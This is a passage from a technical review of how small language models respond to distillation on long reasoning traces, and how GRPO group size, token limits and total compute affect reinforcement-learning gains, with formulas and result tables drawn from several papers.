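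Training on 8,000 traces lowered accuracy across all three families. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original 24%. Even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. More traces brought the scores back up, and larger models recovered sooner:

- Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly exceeded its original score after 32,000 traces.
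- Gemma-3-1B was still at 15% after 220,000 traces, compared with 24% before training.
- Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11% after 220,000 traces, compared with 14% before training.

Unlike Li's experiment, this one includes the models' original scores, so it shows that training actually lowered them. It also shows that a result from 5,000 or 8,000 traces can reverse with more data, at least for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

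Answers became much longer after the first 8,000 traces, then shorter as the data grew. At 32,000 traces, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 4,000 tokens per answer, while the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 5,000 and scored 13 points lower. Luo and colleagues suspect that a model first copies the surface of long reasoning and only later learns its structure.

### Why a longer answer can contain more mistakes

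To see how quickly models pick up the surface features of reflection, Luo and colleagues counted answers that did things such as rechecking a step or reconsidering an approach. They identified these answers by combining a keyword search with GPT-4o-mini's classifications. Among the Qwen models, the share of reflective answers rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Reflection may have made them longer, but a longer answer also has more places for a phrase such as "check again" to occur.

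Token probabilities changed similarly in Li's experiments. After training on long traces, the tokens that shifted most in the models' rankings were largely stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

Luo and colleagues argue that the extra length then lowers accuracy because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a solution has $n$ steps, that each goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, and that a single error spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is

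$$P=(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the error rate is 0.5% per step, the chance of getting every step right is about 61% for 100 steps and only 0.7% for 1,000. By this calculation, a trace ten times as long would be almost useless unless the error rate per step fell sharply.

Long traces don't fit the model's assumptions, because many of their steps exist to find and undo earlier errors. If the solver catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, and its checks spoil a correct step with probability $f$, the chance becomes roughly

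$$P=(1-\varepsilon(1-c)-f)^n.$$

A solver that repairs 90% of its errors and never spoils a correct step succeeds on 1,000 steps about 61% of the time, as often as it would on 100 steps without checking. Its success rate drops to 8% if it repairs only half its errors, or if it repairs 90% but spoils one correct step in 500. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the same kind of trace could help a strong model and harm a weak one because the benefit depends on how well the model checks its steps. Some errors do no harm because they occur in an approach that the solver later abandons.

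Repeated checks can also fail because the model makes the same mistake each time. One of Luo's examples is the sum (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Qwen2.5-3B solved it in a few lines before training. After training on 8,000 long traces, it did the multiplication correctly but then calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290. It repeated this error in later checks and marked the result as correct. It also tried adding the last three numbers first, which gave 190, but made a new error when adding 190 to 11,250. After more than 5,000 tokens, it answered 11,430. The copy trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work at length, but got 11,440.

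This sum comes from a test that Luo and colleagues designed to leave out mathematical knowledge and the choice of strategy. The test has 400 random expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations, whole numbers from 1 to 100, and whole-number intermediate results. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy gradually recovered with more traces. Most other models followed the same pattern. The exceptions were the two smallest Llama models, which had started below 20%.

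The results fit the error-accumulation argument, but they don't isolate length as the cause, because training changed the models' arithmetic, style and checking habits along with the length of their answers.

### The same problems with shorter traces

Kim and colleagues came closer to a direct test of the length conjecture. They made a series of teachers by averaging the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions. The teacher's solutions became shorter as the short-answer model's share grew. They used only problems that every teacher had answered correctly.

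They trained three students of at most 1 billion parameters. The table gives accuracies on 200 MATH-500 problems for one series, in which the longest solutions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Length of training solutions (words) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,348 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| 679 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 14.4 |
| 289 | 33.8 | 28.5 | 19.3 |
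| No training | 35.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 |

Halving the length of the solutions raised accuracy by 4 to 12 points, with the same problems and the same number of solutions. This supports Chen and colleagues' conjecture. But the teacher's shorter solutions also contained fewer hesitation words such as "wait", which may explain part of the gain. Even with shorter solutions, only one student in this table, the Llama model, scored higher after training than before.

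Much of the loss came from answers that hit the token limit before finishing. With the longest solutions in this series, 61% to 87% of the students' answers did so. Across all three series of teachers, the longest training solutions averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but the students trained on them wrote 2,800 to 7,000. They had learned to keep writing but not when to stop. Among completed answers, those students were usually more accurate than the students of the short-answer teachers. However, they completed fewer and easier problems, so this doesn't show that they reasoned better.

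Kim and colleagues also looked for what the students had kept from the long traces. They trained each student through an adapter that could change each weight matrix along only 16 directions. Students of the more reflective teachers shared five to eight of these directions, and students of the short-answer teachers largely lacked them. Removing the shared directions from the students with the longest training solutions had these average effects:

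| | Hesitation words per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the longest solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| Same, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |
| Same, answers cut to equal length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0 |
| Untrained | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |

Cutting the answers short recovered only 2 of the 13 points that the students had lost, while removing the directions recovered 11. The shortened answers were still poor, so errors that accumulate late in an answer can't explain most of the loss. But the cut also interrupted reasoning that had not yet reached a result, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated errors.

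Kim and colleagues then added the shared directions, at double strength, to students of the short-answer teachers. Hesitation appeared early in the answers, but the students now finished at most 23% of them, compared with 78% to 96% before. At this scale, the students seem to have kept the style of long reasoning but not the ability to finish it. The shared directions may contain most of what training had added, rather than a separate store of "thinking", because removing them returned the students to roughly their untrained behaviour for two of the three teacher series. In many cases, removing the largest components of the update had almost the same effect.

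### Too few passes over the traces

Kopiczko and colleagues showed that more passes over the same traces can teach a 7-billion-parameter model to finish its answers. The drop in small models might therefore come from too little training on long traces, in which case more repetition would fix it. Li and colleagues trained their models for only two passes. Kim and colleagues trained theirs for three passes over at most about 2,300 solutions, or roughly 100 to 200 updates. They acknowledge that their student models may be in the dip that Luo and colleagues reported, from which only larger models recover fully with more data.

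Luo's smallest datasets got more training than that. The passes and batch sizes that Luo and colleagues list imply the following totals:

| Traces | Passes | Batch size | Updates | Traces processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 32 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| 128,000 | 3 | 128 | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 220,000 | 2 | 128 | 3,400 | 440,000 |

The number of updates hardly changed, so too few updates can't explain why 8,000 traces did worst. But the model trained on 220,000 traces processed almost 14 times as much text and used batches 16 times as large, which make the direction of each update less noisy. All runs had the same peak learning rate. The recovery may reflect more varied traces, more total training or larger batches.

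This also removes an apparent conflict with Kopiczko and colleagues, who found that many passes over a few traces beat one pass over many traces. They kept the total number of traces processed fixed, while in Luo's experiment it grew with the dataset. A run that made 55 passes over the 8,000 traces in batches of 128 would match the largest run in both total traces processed and updates. If a small model recovered under those conditions, it would have needed more training, which doesn't require generating new traces.

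There is some evidence that repetition may not be enough at 0.5 billion parameters. Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes over 920 long solutions, or about 3,700 updates. It learned to produce long reasoning traces but often failed to end them within the token limit. After another 60 steps of RL, it wrote more than the original model but still scored no higher. However, all 920 solutions belonged to only ten problems, so this is a weak test of repetition with a broader dataset. Chen and colleagues also kept the dataset small so that training would change the model's style of output without teaching it much mathematics.

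### Reinforcement learning after long traces

If training on long traces first makes a model hesitate too much and stop too late, RL might repair this, because it rewards only attempts that reach a correct answer. Luo and colleagues tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They started each model from three points: the original, the copy trained on 8,000 traces, and the copy trained on 128,000. Every run used about 8,000 MATH problems, matched in difficulty to the model, and 8 rollouts per problem.

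At all three sizes, the copy trained on 8,000 traces was less accurate than the original throughout RL and wrote longer answers. The copy trained on 128,000 traces gained accuracy faster than the original and ended well above it. Early in RL, answers from the models trained on long traces became shorter and more accurate, while those from the original models changed little.

The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model show that scores before RL can be misleading. The copy trained on 128,000 traces started below the original, but after RL it scored 13% above the baseline and more than 60% above its own starting score, both in relative terms. Both trained copies had looked like failures before RL, but this one turned out to be the best starting point, so a developer who discarded every checkpoint that scored below the original would have lost it.

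These runs don't show that the damage from training on 8,000 traces is permanent. Luo and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, half the limit in their tests, so a model that wrote very long answers had more of its attempts cut off without a reward. A longer limit or more training might have helped it. The better checkpoint had also processed twelve times as many traces. Even so, the nine RL runs took about 5,000 GPU hours in total, twice as many as the supervised training of all nine models.

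### When supervised gains transfer

Competition mathematics may be a bad place to look for gains, because instruction-tuned models have already trained on so much of it. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. They split each task's questions between training and testing and used every correct solution from each teacher. Accuracy averaged 69.1% with the long-trace teacher and 68.1% with the short-solution teacher across these tasks and students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training improved the students consistently on ten tasks, but the smallest students showed the expected advantage from short solutions on only two of those.

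Two more tasks, on which the teachers' lead was somewhat smaller, show how much the result can depend on the task. One consists of arithmetic expressions, and the other is counting the objects in a list. The table gives accuracy before training and after training on each kind of solution.

| Model | Arithmetic, before | Short | Long | Counting, before | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
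| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 | 62 | 83 | 48 | 43 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 84 | 93 | 56 | 51 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 94 | 98 | 62 | 51 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 96 | 82 | 82 | 53 | 40 |

Training on solutions from the same reasoning teacher tripled the smallest model's accuracy on arithmetic and nearly halved it on counting. Each score comes from one training run and about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but both of these changes are far larger. The arithmetic gain required at most 150 solutions, whereas in Luo's experiment, training on 8,000 traces for general mathematics problems made most models worse at arithmetic. The results probably differ because the training and test questions in BIG-Bench Hard closely resemble each other, so a model can learn one procedure and reuse it. The traces for these puzzles may also be shorter than those for competition problems.

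There is thus no fixed solution length above which a small model can't learn. On narrow tasks, even a 0.5-billion-parameter model can gain from a few long solutions. For mathematics in general, smaller models need more data to recover from the initial drop in performance. In Luo's recipe, 16,000 traces were enough at 14 billion parameters and 32,000 at 1.5 billion, while 220,000 were too few for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. With only a few thousand traces, shorter solutions are the safer choice at 3 billion parameters and below, though training on them may still be worse than not training the model further.

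Given these figures, Chen and colleagues should have expected little from their supervised stage. Their model had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 30,000 long solutions, far fewer than the 220,000 that failed to restore a model of the same size. Their explanation is plausible, since shorter solutions to the same problems did less harm in Kim's experiment, but trouble ending its answers or too little training could have given the model similar scores. A developer can easily check for the ending problem by counting unfinished answers before paying for more solutions from a teacher model.

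## What more attempts per problem buy in reinforcement learning

Generating more rollouts per problem makes a group more likely to contain both the successes and the failures that GRPO needs. It also makes each update less noisy, but the same budget then allows fewer updates. The best group size therefore depends on how often the model already solves the problem and on how many rollouts the developer can run.

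### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All $N$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^N$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Any other outcome is a mixed group, so

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
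| 1.4% | 11% | 20% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99.4% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 is almost always wasted, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance of being mixed. The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so small groups are wasted as often on a problem the model solves 99% of the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. Wasted groups are common in practice. In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), most groups of eight rollouts were either all correct or all wrong.

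Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a success, however. At a 0.1% success rate, 512 rollouts have a 40% chance of containing at least one success, whether they form one group of 512 or 32 groups of 16. The large group only puts the rare successes into a single update. If the model can never solve a problem ($p=0$), no group size helps, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no method of choosing problems can create a gradient there either.

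A mixed group can also have very little effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of a problem's update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$, where $k$ is the number of successes. This factor is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.24 for one success in 16, and 0.04 for one in 512. The same paper estimates how large $N$ must be for the average update to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group strength:

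$$N \gtrsim \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=10\%$, this gives at least 5 rollouts at a success rate of 50%, about 90 at 1.4%, and about 1,250 at 0.1%.

### Fifty solutions to one hard problem

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of training on a single AIME 2025 problem, counting the ways to pair up the corners of a regular 24-sided polygon with 12 segments of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct failed on all 4,096 attempts (the paper's appendix gives 8,192). After 4,096 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.07%, or it could be far lower. At 0.07%, a group of 512 rollouts would include both successes and failures less than a third of the time.

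Chen and colleagues then trained the model on 50 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, after which it solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts, or 1.4%. At that rate, a group of 512 attempts contains about seven successes on average, so nearly every group includes both successes and failures. After 50 RL updates with groups of this size, or 25,600 rollouts, accuracy on the problem reached 80%.

The teacher's solutions contained steps that the model almost never wrote, and training on them probably raised its success rate at least tenfold. RL alone might have needed many thousands of rollouts for a single success. But after training on the 50 solutions, the model still failed almost 99% of the time, and it took RL to make its rare successes frequent. The experiment trains and measures accuracy on the same single problem, so it shows how the two methods can complement each other, but not how often they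 will.

### Less noise in each update

Larger groups also make each update less noisy, even for problems where almost every group is already mixed. Each update relies on a random sample of attempts, so its direction is partly random. The variance of this noise is proportional to $1/N$, so going from 16 to 512 attempts reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7.

Chen and colleagues used this relationship to calculate how much accuracy a model gains per rollout. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and let $g$ be the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. Let $\Sigma$ describe the noise from a single rollout and $H$ the curvature of accuracy as the parameters change. For one update on one problem, the expected gain in accuracy is approximately

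$$\eta\, g^\top g+\frac{\eta^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is normally negative, because random movement around a good set of parameters tends to lower accuracy. Dividing by $N$ gives the efficiency

$$E=\frac{\eta}{N}\mu_p-\left(\frac{\eta}{N}\right)^2\mu_n,$$

with $\mu_p=g^\top g$ and $\mu_n=-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$. Efficiency depends on the learning rate and the group size only through their ratio, and it peaks at

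$$\frac{\eta}{N}=\frac{\mu_p}{2\mu_n}.$$

At half this ratio, each rollout brings 75% of the maximum gain. At twice the ratio, the gain is zero, and at higher ratios, training makes the model worse. A group that is too small is therefore riskier than one that is too large. With the learning rate fixed, a group four times larger than the optimum retains 44% of the best efficiency, while a group four times smaller makes the model less accurate with every update.

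The derivation assumes Gaussian noise that shrinks as $1/N$ and a learning rate so small that training behaves like a continuous process. For Adam, the optimizer that most RL runs use, Chen and colleagues also assume that the gradient changes slowly and that $N$ is large enough to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. Because $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ differ between problems and change during training, a developer can't use the formula to choose a group size in advance.

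It also has a limit that matters for large groups. A long update step can overshoot even when its direction is perfectly accurate, and that error doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. Multiplying both $\eta$ and $N$ by eight can therefore lower efficiency per rollout, even though $\eta/N$ stays the same. Cheng and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 64 with 128 problems per batch. Raising the learning rate eightfold made training unstable, while raising it by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, worked best.

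For hard problems, Chen and colleagues replace $N$ with the average number of rollouts that end up in mixed groups:

$$\hat N=N\left[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\right].$$

At a success rate of 1.4%, $\hat N$ is only 3.2 for a group of 16, so the effective ratio $\eta/\hat N$ is five times the nominal $\eta/N$. A learning rate that suits easier problems could then do harm. For a group of 512, $\hat N$ is almost 512. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend removing problems the model can't solve, using large groups for hard ones, and lowering $\eta/N$ when training fails. Replacing $N$ with $\hat N$ is a rule of thumb rather than part of the proof, since a group in which every attempt fails adds no noise either.

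A small test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is consistent with this advice. For the same total number of rollouts, groups of 40 for easier problems and 160 for the hardest gave a higher pass@16 than groups of 80 for all ten problems. Two hard problems accounted for most of the difference. But Chen and colleagues also trained on the easier and harder problems in separate runs, so group size may not explain the whole gain.

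### Larger groups or more updates

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of one million rollouts allows about 3,900 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, but only 61 at 512. Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off between rollouts per problem and number of updates in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, published in March 2026. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct), using about 120,000 hours of H200 GPU time. As before, the budget is the total number of rollouts, $C=B\cdot N\cdot M$.

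The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with group sizes of 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem and batches of 32 to 1,024 problems. For each group size, Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve of accuracy on held-out problems against the total number of rollouts used. They then looked for the group size with the highest curve at each total.

Small groups improved the model quickly at first but levelled off early, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. The best $N$ rose with the budget and then stopped rising. On easy problems with 32 problems per batch, groups of 512 were still better than groups of 2,048 at the largest budgets. Cheng and colleagues attribute this limit to the fixed set of problems, since the model eventually learns little from more attempts at the same ones. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, groups of 512 led to overfitting,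 and the best size stopped rising at 256.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 30% to 60% | 0% to 6.25% |
| Training problems | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| What larger groups mainly improve | Reliability | Coverage |
| Effect of changing $N$ on the score | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Effect of changing $B$ on the score | 1.9% | 2.2% |

Cheng and colleagues measured reliability by counting the problems on which all four of a model's attempts were correct, and coverage by pass@4. The best group size for reliability was larger than the best size for coverage on easy problems and smaller on hard ones.

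The mixed-group formula probably explains this. As a model improves on easy problems, its failures become rare, so only a large group of attempts is likely to include a failure it can learn from. Large groups also help the model find its first correct solutions to hard problems, where successes are rare.

The group size that gave the best average score was smaller for hard problems than for easy ones, and groups of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller groups did. With large groups, most rollouts go to problems that still give no signal. Smaller groups allow more updates on problems the model has begun to solve. In another test, on problems the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups increased coverage but lowered the average score, and reliability was highest with groups of 64.

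Some of the difference between the easy and hard columns may come from training settings rather than problem difficulty. The easy runs included a penalty for drifting from the base model and a bonus for varied outputs. The hard runs omitted both because they made training on hard problems unstable.

Cheng and colleagues also found that large groups reduce interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Some easy problems, which the model had solved at least 30% of the time before RL, ended training with a success rate close to zero. For the same number of rollouts, progress was more even with groups of 128 than with groups of 8. In their theory, a model trained on a single problem gains more from extra updates than from larger groups, so interference may be why large groups do well in practice.

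Other papers disagree about whether the best group size depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found, like Cheng and colleagues, that small groups were better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a best size that depends on the model and the training data but not on the budget. The two findings partly agree at large budgets, where the best size in Cheng's experiments stops changing.

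In other studies, group size hardly mattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports that a paper called "It Takes Two" found that groups of 2 did as well as groups of 16 on most reasoning tests. This is plausible for problems of medium difficulty, since at a success rate of 50%, half of all groups of 2 are mixed, with one correct attempt and one incorrect, while at 0.1% only one in 500 is. In *C-GRPO* (2026), raising the group size from 8 to 128 increased accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.8% to 55.3%. A single training run in that study has a standard error of around 4 points, so the 16-fold increase had no clear effect.

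A developer also doesn't have to give every problem the same number of rollouts, and changing how they are distributed can matter even when the total stays the same. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts each problem's success rate from recent attempts and divides the rollouts to minimize noise in the update. *CoBA-RL* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more rollouts to easier problems early in training and shifts towards harder ones as the model improves. With an average of 16 rollouts per problem, this raised the mean score on five mathematics tests from 42.2 to 46.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 31.6 to 35.8 for one with 1.7 billion. Shifting from hard problems to easy ones instead gave the 7-billion-parameter model only 44.5.

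### From 16 to 512 rollouts after training has stalled

If training with small groups levels off early, larger groups might help a stalled model improve again. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps with ProRL, its recipe for unusually long RL training, after which further steps brought little improvement. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point in two ways. One run kept ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem and 512 problems per step. The other used 512 rollouts per problem and 128 problems per step, with the learning rate raised by the square root of the increase in batch size.

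| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Rollouts (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

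Liu, Lu and colleagues matched the runs by hours on the same hardware, not by total rollouts. The run with 512 rollouts per problem scored higher after 123 hours than the run with 16 did after 134 hours, by 0.8 points in mathematics, 0.7 in programming and 1.4 on puzzles. When the total numbers of rollouts were nearly equal (11.2 million and 10.4 million), the differences were 0.6, 0.6 and 1.3 points. The highest scores, in the last row, took 30% more hours and almost twice as many total rollouts as the longest run with 16 per problem.

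These gains are small. About two-thirds of the 0.8-point lead in mathematics comes from AIME 2024, where the 3.3-point lead amounts to one problem out of 30. Across more than 10,000 test problems, the average difference in pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points after each model had trained for about 140 hours. With so many problems, the difference is statistically clear ($t=4.84$). But the test accounts for variation between problems, not between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind. Liu, Lu and colleagues consider a small gain meaningful for a model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of RL. The gain is better evidence that the stalled model could still improve than that 512 rollouts are worth the compute.

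The experiment also doesn't show which change caused the gain, because the number of problems per step and the learning rate changed along with the group size. It included no group sizes between 16 and 512, so a group of 64 might have done as well. Liu, Lu and colleagues name this gap as the experiment's main limitation.

Some of the advantage came from using the hardware more efficiently. The GPUs generated 72.4 rollouts per second with groups of 512 and 36.5 with groups of 16, because attempts at the same problem can share part of the computation and keep the processors busier. Generation is one part of each step, so the whole run processed only about 47% more rollouts per hour.

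Larger groups also wasted a smaller share of attempts. The share in mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong answers, rose from 41% to 62%. By the formula, a group of 512 has more than a 5% chance of being all correct or all wrong only if the model's success rate on the problem is below about 0.6% or above about 99.4%. More than a third of the training problems were probably in these two ranges, so the model learned little from them even with 512 attempts at each.

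Liu, Lu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for large groups. An update raises the probability of the correct answers in the sample, but it can lower the probability of correct answers that the sample missed. An answer with probability $p$ does not appear in any of $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$, so this side effect shrinks as the group grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options out of 128,000, small groups lowered the probability of some correct options, and very large groups prevented this. However, the theory treats an answer as a single token. A solution to a mathematics problem has thousands of tokens, and no practical group size could cover the possible solutions.

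### Enough tokens to reach an answer

More attempts can't help if the token limit cuts all of them off before they reach an answer. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this constraint with the ratio

$$\xi=\frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where $H$ is now the token limit for one attempt and $T$ is the number of tokens the model writes before it first reaches a correct solution. If a model needs 2,000 tokens on average, a limit of 1,000 gives $\xi=0.5$ and a limit of 4,000 gives $\xi=2$.

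According to the theory, the model learns most from each rollout when $\xi$ is near 1, where successes and failures are both common. As $\xi$ falls far below 1, successes become so rare that the number of rollouts needed for reliable progress grows without bound. When $\xi$ is much larger than 1, the model usually succeeds, each update brings less improvement, and the number of rollouts needed to guarantee further progress grows with the square of $\xi$. Under a particular assumption about how solution lengths vary, Wachi and colleagues calculate that the optimal $\xi$ is between 1.0 and 1.4.

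In their measurements, the best range for $\xi$ was 1.5 to 2.0. They generated 100 attempts at each of 20 GSM8K and 20 MATH-500 problems with each of three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. GRPO needs variation in rewards to learn, so they calculated how much the rewards would vary under different token limits. They also trained two of the models with GRPO for 500 steps, using four rollouts per problem. Accuracy was negligible at very low limits, rose sharply as $\xi$ approached 1, and gained little beyond about 1.5.

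The measured ratio $\xi$ does not reflect how often the model solves a problem, because Wachi and colleagues averaged the lengths of correct attempts only. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts can have the same $\xi$ as one it almost always solves. Once the token limit is high enough, a developer therefore still needs the mixed-group formula to choose $N$. The theory also gives higher rewards for earlier solutions, whereas ordinary GRPO training rewards every correct answer equally. Extending the theory to equal rewards remains an open problem.

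Supervised training can raise or lower $\xi$. Wachi and colleagues suggest that it can prepare a model for RL by reducing the number of tokens the model needs to reach a solution. But if training on long traces makes a small model's answers much longer, as in Luo's experiments, $\xi$ falls unless the developer also raises the token limit. The range of 1.5 to 2.0 comes from attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, so it's uncertain whether it suits models that write ten times as much.

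## How far reinforcement learning goes as total compute grows

After a developer has chosen the group size, the token limit and the rest of the recipe, the main remaining choice is how long to train. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores grow with RL compute. Most runs used an 8-billion-parameter model, at the upper end of the small range, which they had first trained on reasoning traces. They measured its pass@1 every 100 updates on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training.

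### The sigmoid law

They describe the growth with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute in GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The model has made half of its total gain at compute $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The fitted values hold for one model, one recipe and one set of training problems.

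A run with their finished recipe, ScaleRL, gave $A=61.0\%$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. Suppose the model started at 36%, so that it could gain 25 points in all. The formula then gives these returns for a doubling of compute:

| GPU-hours | Score (%) | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 636 to 1,271 | 37.6 to 41.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,271 to 2,542 (midpoint) | 41.2 to 48.5 | 7.3 |
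| 2,542 to 5,084 | 48.5 to 55.8 | 7.3 |
| 5,084 to 10,168 | 55.8 to 59.4 | 3.6 |
| 20,336 to 40,672 | 60.5 to 60.9 | 0.3 |

Far above the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about $2^B$, which is 3.8 in this run. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and yields about a quarter of the gain.

The slow start in the first row comes from the formula, not from measurements. Khatri and colleagues excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the training problems, from their fits because scores rose quickly and almost linearly during that time.

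The law was tested by fitting it to the first half of a run and comparing its prediction with the second half. The longest test ran for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to data up to 50,000 hours had a ceiling of 64.5%, and later scores stayed close to the curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. It put the ceiling at 100% when the fit started at 1,500 hours and at 74% when it started at 5,000.

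This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the prediction was easier than the amount of compute suggests. By the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the curve had to predict very little change over the second half of the run.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

The fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL show that two recipes can approach the same ceiling at different speeds, and that one recipe can climb slowly towards a higher ceiling than another.

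| Run | Ceiling $A$ (%) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch of 768 rollouts) | 61.0 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 512 | 60.5 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 64.5 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Token limit of 32,000 instead of 14,000 | 64.5 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings that differed by up to 1.5 points, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. Longer attempts, a much larger batch and a larger model each raised the ceiling by more than that. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 at the same batch size made little difference.

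The first two of these improvements help only after a lot of training. If both runs started at 36%, the one with the longer token limit would be more than 5 points behind the standard run at 16,000 GPU-hours and would overtake it only at about 31,000. A developer who compared them at 16,000 GPU-hours would drop the recipe with the higher ceiling.

Changes to the algorithm are harder to sort into those that raise the ceiling and those that help the model approach it sooner. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the extra precision reduced this mismatch. Replacing the loss function also raised the ceiling substantially. Different ways of scaling the advantages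 performed about equally well. PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generators mid-rollout, mainly helped the model approach its ceiling sooner because the GPUs spent less time idle.

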